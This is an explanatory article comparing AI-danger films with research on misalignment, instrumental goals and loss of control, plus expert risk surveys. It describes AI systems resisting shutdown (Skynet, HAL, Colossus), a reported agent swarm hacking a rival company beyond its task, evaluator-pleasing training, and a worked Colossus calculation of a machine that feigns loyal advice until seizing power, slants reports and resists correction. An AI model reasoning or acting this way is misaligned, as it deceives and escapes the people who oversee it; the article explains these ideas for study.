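# Films, television and documentaries about the dangers of artificial intelligence

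## What a film about AI risk is, and what researchers mean by the risk

Films about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are works for cinema, television or the internet in which an AI system causes serious harm or threatens to. The fictional ones date back to the silent era, and well-known examples include *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The factual ones are mostly less than ten years old. "Artificial intelligence" covers any machine system that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, whether it runs in a robot or on a distant server.

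In a film about AI risk, the threat in the story or argument has to come from AI. A thinking machine in the cast is not enough. *Star Wars* (1977) has two of the best-known robots in cinema, but neither threatens anybody.

### The kinds of risk

AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm. The harm can come from a system's own behaviour, from people who misuse it, or from its effects on society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks in nearly the same way. Its examples of misuse include fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. The report uses the term "malfunctions" for harms from a system's own behaviour, such as invented facts and faulty code. Effects on society include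 pressure on jobs and a slow loss of human skill. People can lose skills even when nobody misuses the software and it works as intended. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at spotting tumours without it.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that differ from what its makers or users intended, even if it has no ill will. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but not afterwards. Misalignment can also arise when people reward a stand-in for what they want. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators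 that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

An instrumental goal is something a system seeks because it helps with almost any aim. The usual example is staying switched on. A system that has to keep a warehouse stocked cannot do so once somebody turns it off, so avoiding the off switch serves the task, although nobody asked for that. The idea matters for film because it gives a machine a reason to resist people even if it bears them no grudge. A survey of 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems will tend towards such goals, or knew only the name.

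Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An example would be a program that copies itself to servers its owner cannot reach and keeps running after the owner tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have given it enough access to do damage. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the ability. The L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported a sharp rise in what it called loss-of-control incidents, including one in which a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into a rival company to solve a problem. OpenAI promised tighter monitoring and temporarily paused the training of a powerful model. People could still intervene,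 so the incident does not meet the strict definition.

The remaining two terms classify harms by size and date, whatever their cause. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples would be an AI-designed virus that kills everyone, or a world in which people survive but have permanently lost any say over their future. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as surveillance, job loss or biased decisions, as when a bank's program turns down good applicants because of where they live.

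### The forms of film

Feature fiction tells an invented story at cinema length. Television drama tells one in episodes, which leaves room for machine characters to change over the years, as in *Battlestar Galactica* (1978, remade in 2003). A documentary feature is a factual film of cinema length, usually with its director's own line of argument. Examples are *Coded Bias* (2020) and *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), which relies on interviews. For a television documentary, by contrast, a broadcaster takes responsibility under its own editorial rules, as the American network PBS did for *In the Age of AI* (2019).

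A staged warning is a short acted film that campaigners or researchers make to show a danger they believe is real. *Slaughterbots* (2017), about small armed drones, is the best known. An online explainer is a video that presents an argument about AI to a general audience, often with one narrator and some animation. The British YouTuber Robert Miles has made many of them.

Fiction, documentaries and staged warnings need to be judged differently. A thriller doesn't need evidence, but it's fair to ask what impression of AI it leaves. A documentary makes claims, so its evidence and choice of speakers matter. A staged warning is harder to judge because it has actors and a script, like fiction, but is meant to be believed, like a documentary. Some films also fall between these forms, such as *Artificial* (2026), a drama about a real company, OpenAI.

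### From *R.U.R.* to the releases of 2026

The fear is older than cinema. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country bans machinery for fear of what it may become. The mathematician Alan Turing referred to the book in 1951 when he predicted that machines would at some stage take control. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", which comes from a Slavonic word for forced labour.

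| Year | Title | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | *R.U.R.* (first staging) | Stage play, Czechoslovakia |
| 1927 | *Metropolis* | Feature fiction, Germany |
| 1957 | *Desk Set* | Feature fiction, USA |
| 1965 | *Alphaville* | Feature fiction, France |
| 1968 | *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Feature fiction, UK and USA |
| 1970 | *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | Feature fiction, USA |
| 1973 | *Westworld* | Feature fiction, USA |
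| 1978 | *Battlestar Galactica* | Television drama, USA |
| 1983 | *WarGames* | Feature fiction, USA |
| 1984 | *The Terminator* | Feature fiction, USA |
| 1995 | *Ghost in the Shell* | Feature fiction, Japan |
| 1999 | *The Matrix* | Feature fiction, USA |
| 2004 | *I, Robot* | Feature fiction, USA |
| 2010 | *Enthiran* | Feature fiction, India |
| 2013 | *Her* | Feature fiction, USA |
| 2015 | *Ex Machina* | Feature fiction, UK |
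| 2017 | *Slaughterbots* | Staged warning |
| 2019 | *iHuman*; *In the Age of AI* | Documentary feature, Norway; television documentary, USA |
| 2020 | *Coded Bias* | Documentary feature, USA |
| 2023 | *M3GAN*; *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* | Feature fiction, USA |
| 2025 | *Companion*; *M3GAN 2.0*; *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* | Feature fiction, USA |
| 2026 | *Mercy*; *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*; *Artificial* | Feature fiction, USA |
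| 2026 | *The AI Doc* | Documentary feature, USA |

This is a selection of mostly American titles. Films with AI in them were rare before 1950, but several have come out every year since the mid-2010s. The most famous images of dangerous AI, including HAL 9000, the Terminator and the Matrix, come from decades when no machine could hold an open-ended conversation, so their writers had no working example to copy.

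### Three questions to ask of every fiction

The machine in a film may be dangerous because it has a will of its own, because it carries out an order in a way nobody meant, or because it does exactly what a bad owner wants. Researchers care most about which of these it is. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who took the extinction risk seriously, said, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A film whose machine hates people describes a different problem from misalignment.

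A dangerous AI system can act through a body, a weapon, a computer network or plain speech. According to the IBTimes article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that such a system could cause chaos "just by talking to people". His reported examples also included engineered viruses and cyberattacks, but not humanoid robots.

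When characters in a film stop a dangerous AI, they may unplug it, defeat it in a fight or persuade it to stop. Specialists disagree about whether switching an AI off would work. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29, though there were only about ten safety researchers.

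The questions also apply to real events. In the 2026 OpenAI incident, the danger came from agents that pursued a task too far and used hacking to do it. The company's staff responded by pausing training and promising closer monitoring.

### How far experts agree on the danger

Experts disagree widely about AI risk, and any comparison of a film with expert opinion has to allow for that. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. In Field's survey, the answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off and thinks talk of catastrophe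 is overblown, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The most quoted number comes from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the pessimists' point of view for granted, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates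 Apocalyptic Risks*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, still describes human judgments of the risk as widely divergent.

A differently worded question gives a very different impression. A team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, counts 3,718 replies. About 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for other misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Karanam takes this as a corrective to headlines about extinction, and it partly is. But it does not contradict the 2023 figures, because somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts points out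 in its *FAQ* that only 4% of the people invited to the London survey responded, compared with 15% for its own. AI Impacts is defending its own work, and 15% is not high either, but a low response rate is a real weakness.

The most detailed recent evidence covers more than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the average expert gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophe here means a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of losses, or comparable harm to public life. The estimates depend heavily on this threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments which set it at 800 million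 deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same date. When the experts were asked to pick three top concerns, their choices varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

All of those answers predate the autumn of 2026, when the argument intensified. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). These are individual judgments by people close to the work,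 and their agreement is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. Optimists reply, according to the L.A. Times, that companies test and monitor their systems, that societies have adjusted to earlier threats such as the Y2K bug, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world. Some cynics add that the leading companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that keeps new competitors out.

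In the newest survey, a small one, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026. Playtech gives the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped. About 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so at least one respondent in nine must have held both views.

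## Stories in which machines rebel

In a rebellion story, machines made to serve people turn on their makers of their own will. Nearly all of these stories follow the same plot. People build artificial servants for dull or dangerous work, and often for fighting. The servants become aware of themselves, or begin to remember how their owners have treated them, and they revolt. The war that follows is usually long, and people either win it or at least survive. The most important point for a comparison with AI research is why the machines stop obeying and attack.

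Čapek's *R.U.R.* set the pattern in 1921, and it ends worse for people than most of the films. A factory on an island sells artificial workers made of synthetic flesh, and governments soon buy them as soldiers. Helena, a visitor who pities the robots, persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more sensitive. Those robots come to resent their masters and lead a revolt that kills everyone on Earth except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. But Helena has burned the formula for making robots and everyone who knew it is dead, so the robots face extinction until two of them fall in love. The play is a poor portrait of a clever enemy, because a machine that planned ahead would have secured the formula before killing the people who understood it.

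### Eight rebellions compared

The best-known titles give quite different answers when one asks why the machine is dangerous, what it acts through and what stops it.

| Work | Why the machine is dangerous | What it acts through | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1921) | Resentment of servitude | Bodies and weapons | Nothing |
| *Metropolis* (1927) | Its owners' orders | Speech, in a human likeness | The workers burn it |
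| *Westworld* (film, 1973) | A spreading fault | Humanoid bodies and guns | Flat batteries, acid and fire |
| *Westworld* (series, first season, 2016) | Memory of abuse, and a founder's plan | Humanoid bodies | Nothing |
| *Blade Runner* (1982) | A wish for a longer life | Strong artificial bodies | A police killer and a built-in lifespan |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | It sees people as a threat | Nuclear missiles, then robots | Human soldiers, and sabotage of its maker |
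| *The Matrix* and its sequels (1999–2003) | A need for energy after a war | A simulated world, and robots | A truce |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2003 remake) | Old servitude and a religious mission | Infiltrators, hacked computers, nuclear weapons | Flight, then an alliance with some of the machines |

*Metropolis* is about two men misusing a robot that never rebels, although most lists of robot revolts include the film. The master of the city tells an inventor to give the robot the face of Maria, a preacher whom the workers trust, so that it can discredit her. The inventor has a grudge against the master and uses the robot to bring down the city instead. The robot incites the workers to smash the machinery that keeps their homes from flooding. Its use of persuasion resembles Hinton's warning about a system that causes chaos by talking to people, although Hinton had in mind an AI acting for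 itself.

In the 1973 film *Westworld*, guests at a holiday park shoot humanoid robots for fun. Faults spread from one robot to the next like an infection. An engineer admits that other computers designed some of the machines and that the staff don't know exactly how they work. Then the robots start killing guests, and the film never gives them a motive. The staff cut the power, but the robots keep running on batteries, and the staff suffocate in the control room because its doors stay locked. The gunfights have aged much worse than the film's ideas about machines that nobody fully understands and a shutdown that backfires.

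The television series gives the robots a grievance that they lack in the film. An update lets them remember their earlier lives, in which guests repeatedly abused and killed them. Their will to rebel is still only partly their own, because one of the park's founders steers them towards revolt.

In *Blade Runner*, a safety measure causes the revolt. Replicants are artificial people who do slave labour on other planets, and their maker limited their lifespan to four years in case they developed emotions. Roy Batty and a few others escape to Earth to have that limit lifted. Batty wants life for its own sake, as a person does, though his wish to stay alive resembles an instrumental goal.

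The machines of *The Matrix* keep people in tanks as a source of electricity because people darkened the sky during the war to cut off the machines' solar power. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers from the think tank Sapience Project, points out that a human body yields about as much electricity as a potato and costs a lot more to farm. Agent Smith, a program that polices the film's simulated world, does hate people and calls humanity a plague, but his hatred isn't the cause of the war.

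In the original *Battlestar Galactica* of 1978, the robot enemies, the Cylons, were the soldiers of an extinct race of alien reptiles, so the series was hardly a rebellion story. The 2003 remake made it one by having people build the Cylons as servants. The remake is also unusually careful in explaining how the machines win. A Cylon in human form seduces a scientist who gives her access to the defence computers, and the fleet's ships go dead when the attack comes. The old warship *Galactica* survives because its commander has refused to network its computers.

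### Skynet's history, step by step

Skynet, the military AI behind the Terminator films, is the example people cite most often. In *Terminator 2*, a Terminator that the human resistance has reprogrammed tells Sarah Connor how the war will begin. A company called Cyberdyne fits its computers to American bombers, which then fly without crews and with a perfect record. Skynet is funded and goes online on 4 August 1997, and humans no longer make decisions about strategic defence. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and "try to pull the plug", Skynet launches its missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

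The handover of the weapons fits well with the argument of Bengio and colleagues, who count the access that people give a system among the conditions for loss of control. The officials in this part of the story give that access because the earlier machines had worked perfectly, not out of malice or particular stupidity.

The fast learning fits the version of the argument in which a single system becomes dangerously capable in a short time. Some researchers expect this, while others expect a slower change spread over many systems.

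The film's treatment of self-awareness doesn't fit the researchers' argument well. In the film, an obedient machine becomes an enemy when it gains self-awareness at 2:14 in the morning. The researchers' argument neither includes nor requires such a moment. In *Domination*, Butterick illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that consumes the planet to make paperclips. The machine needs no "evil sentience" to do this. People only have to describe its task incompletely, which is a much easier mistake to make than accidentally creating a malicious machine.

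Skynet's resistance to being switched off is the closest match, though an imperfect one. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias reads it as an instrumental goal, writing that Skynet can't achieve its goals if it's dead. But the dialogue never mentions a goal that Skynet would fail to reach, so a viewer may just as well conclude that it wants to live, like Batty in *Blade Runner*. This doesn't ruin the comparison, since Eden cites theorists who think self-preservation may be a basic drive of advanced AI or may emerge without anybody programming it. It does hide the most surprising part of the argument, which is that an AI could resist being switched off without having any feelings.

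Skynet's missile launch, its cleverest move in either film, also involves no robots. Skynet fires weapons it already controls and relies on the Russians to retaliate.

After that the resemblance mostly ends. Skynet builds robots in human shape, fights a ground war for some thirty years and loses. A system that can play two nuclear powers against each other could presumably also wait until it was sure of winning, and an engineered virus would kill people faster than its robots do. Optimists argue that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things, and this applies especially to a computer that has just endangered its own power supply by starting a nuclear war. The films avoid this problem by including factories that already run themselves.

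People win in *Terminator 2* because the story requires it. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film, commercial pressure for an upbeat ending leaves "the most efficient killing machine ever created" unable to kill its target. The film's time travel has no counterpart in the research, and nobody in the dispute defends it.

Hatred, the feature that critics mention most, is missing from this account, but it was there at the start. In *Terminator*, his prose outline for the first film, Cameron (1982) has the computer in charge of the missiles decide "to have done with the folly that was Man". It considers humans obsolete and wants to create "real order" on the planet. This first Skynet is a Nazi state run by a computer. Cameron calls the enemy "the cybernetic Reich", survivors are sent to camps for "liquidation", and the hero has a number from one of the camps on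 his forearm.

By the finished film in 1984, the motive had changed. The resistance fighter Kyle Reese explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". Skynet is doing its job as a defence system but defines the enemy far too broadly. In *Terminator 2*, seven years later, people really are a threat to Skynet, because they are trying to switch it off. The motive of Cameron's machine went from contempt to threat assessment to self-defence, and each version came closer to what researchers now worry about. The imagery changed much less. The camps, the skulls and the killer that never stops all remained, which may be why so many people remember a machine that hates.

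### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who take the danger seriously hate having it compared to these stories. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021 that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on AI risk by showing robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and shoot everyone. In a 2018 conversation, the podcaster Sam Harris called spontaneous malice a "cartoon fear". His guest Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. Eden describes a more specific harm, which is that critics keep attacking the plots of films and have even attributed those plots to researchers who had disowned them, although nearly all serious writers on superintelligence reject the robot uprising and think the danger is that AI would be indifferent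 to people.

Researchers who think the danger is overblown also dislike the comparison. They think the films make a false fear look credible, whereas Piper thinks they make a real one look ridiculous. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, told the BBC that the uncontrollable, all-powerful AI of the films is "not going to happen". Yglesias takes the annoyance of the unworried researchers as good evidence that the worried ones should embrace the films, but that doesn't follow, because a misleading film could annoy both groups.

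The best-known defence of comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* is *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022), a blog essay that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. The essay bases the case for concern on two claims, that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet. The essay quotes dialogue from the two films to show that Skynet acts out of self-preservation and never out of hatred, and suggests that critics have confused it with *The Matrix*. skluug suspects that people really deny the likeness because they fear sounding crazy, and thinks the denial backfires because somebody who is told that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then hears a description of machines exterminating humanity, will wonder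 what the speaker is hiding.

Nothing in Skynet's history in *Terminator 2* supports "deep loathing" or spontaneous malice, so skluug is right on the facts, and Piper and Harris's reason for rejecting the comparison doesn't hold. The charge that such denials are "fundamentally dishonest", which skluug later withdrew as too idealistic, goes too far because a person making them can honestly have the robots in mind.

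Most viewers think of the robots. The steps that match the research take up about a minute of dialogue in each film, and the war and the chases fill the rest. One reader on the forum objected that the films spend hours undermining the message for every few minutes of token support for it. Audiences did not always see the machines as a threat, either. Brians (2016), in *Nuclear Holocausts*, a study of atomic war in fiction, recalls a cinema audience that cheered the Terminator on, and quotes a *Village Voice* critic who saw the same thing. Another forum reader, who often explains AI risk to newcomers, found that people had little trouble setting the time travel and the androids aside, and that the film made the danger feel real to them. These accounts are anecdotal and conflicting.

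A stronger objection than the one about hatred is that the film would mislead viewers about what to expect. Somebody who learned about AI risk from *Terminator 2* would watch for a machine that becomes self-aware and for robots with guns. They would also expect humanity to get a second chance, since in the film most people die and the survivors still win. Researchers who fear a sudden loss of control expect no such war, because a system that far ahead of people would leave them no way to fight. skluug partly accepts this and answers that AI risk would then be "worse than Terminator". That reply addresses how bad things could get, but it doesn't help people recognize the danger, and a public that looks for androids will pay little attention to a decision to let software run the missiles.

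Yglesias suggests that AI safety researchers who are asked whether their job is about *The Terminator* should say "Basically!" and add at once that they worry about Skynet's decision about humanity, which happens off screen, and not about androids and shotguns. This answer directs the listener to the plausible part of the film. He also thinks the series gets the politics right. Sarah Connor destroys the research behind Skynet in the second film, but in *Terminator 3* (2003) the military has built it anyway, because competing armies don't give up a weapon after one act of sabotage. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores that sequel but has a similar outcome, with another military AI in Skynet's role.

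The comparison also covers only part of the field. Paul Christiano opens *What failure looks like* by saying that a powerful, malicious AI taking its makers by surprise is probably not how things will go wrong. In his first scenario, machines get better at delivering whatever people can measure, and society drifts away from what people want. No Terminator film shows this. In his second, systems that seek influence spread through the economy and then break down together. The journalist Dylan Matthews described both in a Vox article, under the headline claim that disaster "won't look like the Terminator", and took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano corrected him, saying that control of the military was a central example of what he meant and that the second scenario "really is more like Terminator".

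On the podcast, Piper suggested that AI risk looks more like Philip Morris, the cigarette company. The comparison fits many present harms, in which firms profit from a product while other people bear the damage. But it leaves out the possibility that an AI system would resist its maker's attempts to withdraw it, which is the part of Skynet's story that researchers take seriously.

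## Stories in which a machine carries out its task against its makers

A machine in a film can do terrible damage while doing its job, even if nobody has mistreated it or made it self-aware. It follows an order in a way the people who gave it never intended, or it works out what the order implies and goes much further than they would. Researchers call an aim misspecified when the stated goal leaves out something people care about.

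### A broom that fetches too much water

The simplest example, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" sequence of Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), involves magic rather than a computer. It is based on a story from a 1797 poem by Goethe. Mickey Mouse is tired of carrying water for his master, so he puts on the sorcerer's hat, brings a broom to life, has it carry the water and falls asleep. When he wakes up, the workshop is flooding. He chops the broom to pieces, but the splinters grow into new brooms and fetch even more water. Only the sorcerer can end the spell, which he does when he comes home.

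Nate Soares, who then headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, told Nautilus that the scene with Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* was a much better illustration of AI going wrong than the Terminator films. Mickey wants a full cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop because that is an excellent way to be extra sure the cauldron is full and stays full, not because it is rebelling. Soares had already used the scene in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), which then turns to the problem of suspend buttons.

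Suppose the broom scores one point only if the cauldron is full. After a few trips it is 99% sure of its point, but there might be a leak, and another bucket would make it 99.5% sure. The flood doesn't lower its score, so that bucket is worth carrying, and so is the next one. A clever broom would also keep away from the axe, because anybody who tries to stop it puts the point at risk.

Disney's broom never looks into the cauldron and behaves much like a pump without an off switch. The sequence illustrates an incomplete order very well, but the broom lacks the intelligence that makes such an order so dangerous.

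The mathematician Norbert Wiener had used the same fable decades earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), to warn that people may be too slow to stop a machine. If the apprentice had needed to look up the counterspell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In Disney's version, Mickey floats on the spell book as he searches it for the counterspell. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't interrupt "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

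Six later films give the machine a mind, and usually weapons as well.

| Work | The instruction | The machine's reading | The harm | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fantasia* (1940) | Fetch water | Never stop fetching water | A flood | The sorcerer |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Inform the crew accurately, but hide the mission's purpose | Without a crew there is nobody to deceive (in the novel) | Four deaths | An astronaut removes its memory |
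| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Prevent war | Rule the world | Missile strikes, executions, dictatorship | Nothing |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Win a simulated nuclear war | Win it with real missiles | The world comes close to war | It learns that nobody can win |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | Let no human being come to harm | Protect humanity from itself | A violent curfew | A detective destroys it |
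| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Defend the world | Remove humanity | A ruined city, and nearly extinction | Superheroes |
| *M3GAN* (2023) | Protect one child | Kill whoever threatens her | Four people and a dog die | The child, with a screwdriver |

### HAL's two orders

HAL 9000 runs the spaceship *Discovery* on its voyage to Jupiter. Astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and three others are in hibernation. HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission and then reports that part of the antenna is about to fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but HAL reads their lips through the window. HAL kills Poole outside the ship, turns off the sleepers' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory modules one by one. He learns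 the real purpose of the voyage only then, from a recorded message, though HAL had known it all along.

Nobody in *2001: A Space Odyssey* explains why HAL was wrong about the antenna, so a viewer may reasonably conclude that it broke down or was lying. But HAL tells Bowman why it locked him out: the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it. Skynet's story includes no such reason. HAL names a task that it couldn't finish if people disconnected it, so its resistance looks like an instrumental goal even to somebody who knows nothing else about the plot.

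Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, explains much more clearly why HAL attacks the crew. HAL is meant to pass on information accurately, but it also has orders to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. If the crew were dead, it would no longer have to lie to them. HAL also fears being disconnected, which it equates with death because it has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again.

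In the sequel, *2010* (a novel in 1982 and a film in 1984), HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, is furious to discover that HAL was given contradictory instructions. He had built it to process information without distortion or concealment, and officials then ordered it to keep a secret. In the film, the order came from the White House. Each instruction made sense to the people who gave it, but nobody tested the two together. This is a believable way for a machine's aim to go wrong, and a more useful warning than a story about a computer that goes mad.

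In the second half of *2010*, the crew of another ship need HAL to fire *Discovery*'s engines so that they can escape, although doing so will destroy HAL. Chandra tells HAL the truth, and it agrees. This fits the idea of an instrumental goal quite well. Staying switched on is useful only as long as it serves the task, and here the task requires HAL's destruction.

### Colossus as a decision problem

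Colossus is an American supercomputer in charge of the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. Its makers have put it inside a mountain with its own reactor and a radioactive moat, so that no enemy can reach it, but they can't reach it either. It soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link. When the two governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. Colossus shoots down the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys an oil field and a nearby town. The governments give in. Colossus absorbs Guardian and announces that it has prevented war, as its makers intended, and that people must now obey it or die.

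Its reasoning is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a machine's only instruction is to minimise the chance of nuclear war over the next fifty years. It has two options.

It can advise governments, which keep their weapons and sometimes ignore the advice. The chance of war is then 10%.

The machine can also seize the weapons and rule. This works 90% of the time, and no war follows because nobody else has the means to fight one. In the other 10% of cases it fails, and the confusion brings a 40% chance of war. The total risk of war from ruling is therefore 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 40% = 4%.

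The machine rules because four is less than ten, and it doesn't have to enjoy power or think badly of people to do so. The instruction also doesn't count deaths outside a war, so the machine can kill people to enforce obedience without doing worse at its task. Near the end of the film, Colossus sets off two missiles as a punishment and kills thousands.

The same calculation can also make the machine act as a loyal adviser. If an attempt to seize power had a 50% chance of failing, ruling would carry a 20% risk of war, and the machine would go on advising. It would seize power once the chance of failure fell below 25%. People who watched it while it was advising would see nothing wrong, and its instruction would be the same before and after the seizure.

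Suppose the machine now counts a war as 100 points of harm and the loss of self-government, which happens only if the seizure succeeds, as *F* points. The expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points if the machine advises and 4 + 0.9*F* points if it rules. It picks the option with less expected harm.

| Choice | Cost if only war counts | Cost if *F* = 5 | Cost if *F* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
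| Rule | 4 | 8.5 | 22 |

With *F* at 5, the machine still takes over, because the result changes only when freedom is worth about 6.7 points. With *F* at 20, it advises. But if a crisis raised the chance of war under advice to 30%, the expected loss would be 30 points from advising and still 22 from ruling, so the machine would seize the weapons. Giving freedom a fixed value therefore protects it only until a larger expected loss outweighs it.

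The machine also needs some way to measure freedom. If the test is whether elected leaders still sign the orders, it could send them slanted reports until they sign whatever it recommends. If this lowers the chance of war to 5%, the strategy's total penalty is 5 points, because by that test nobody has lost any freedom. It therefore beats honest advice at any value of *F*.

The makers could replace the penalty for taking command with a flat ban, which would hold even in the crisis. They would still have to define "taking command" well enough to rule out the slanted reports.

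Any of this is also hard to add later, because a machine that already follows the first instruction would resist the edit. It would estimate a 4% risk of war if it rules and 10% if people edit it into an adviser. In the film, programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and it has them executed. Colossus later promises Forbin, its designer, that he will come to love it, and he shouts "Never!"

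### *WarGames* and the rules of victory

*WarGames* begins with a drill in which many American missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Systems engineers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, decide that people are the weak point. The launch controls go to WOPR, a computer that plays war games and learns from them. David Lightman, a teenage hacker, dials into it, mistakes it for a game company's computer and starts a round of "Global Thermonuclear War". He disconnects, but WOPR keeps playing. It doesn't distinguish between the game and reality, so it shows the generals a simulated Soviet attack as if it were real and then tries to crack the launch codes. The officers can't shut the computer down, because the missiles would fire automatically if it went offline.

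Wiener had described something very close to this 23 years earlier. He expected that armies would let learning machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to practise on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for victory in the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "on points" in a way that destroyed the country.

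WarGames influenced American policy on computer security. At the end of the film, Lightman and WOPR's designer save the world by making the computer play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game is a draw. WOPR then runs through all its nuclear wars, finds no winner in any of them and gives up. The scene is lovely but weak as an argument. Wiener uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a game with a complete theory, and he says that war has none. WOPR partly makes up for this by checking its wars one by one, but whether a war has a winner depends on how one keeps score. If the side with fewer dead won, many of those wars would have a winner and WOPR would launch. The happy ending therefore depends on somebody having written sensible rules of victory before the story starts.

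### Machines that protect people too well

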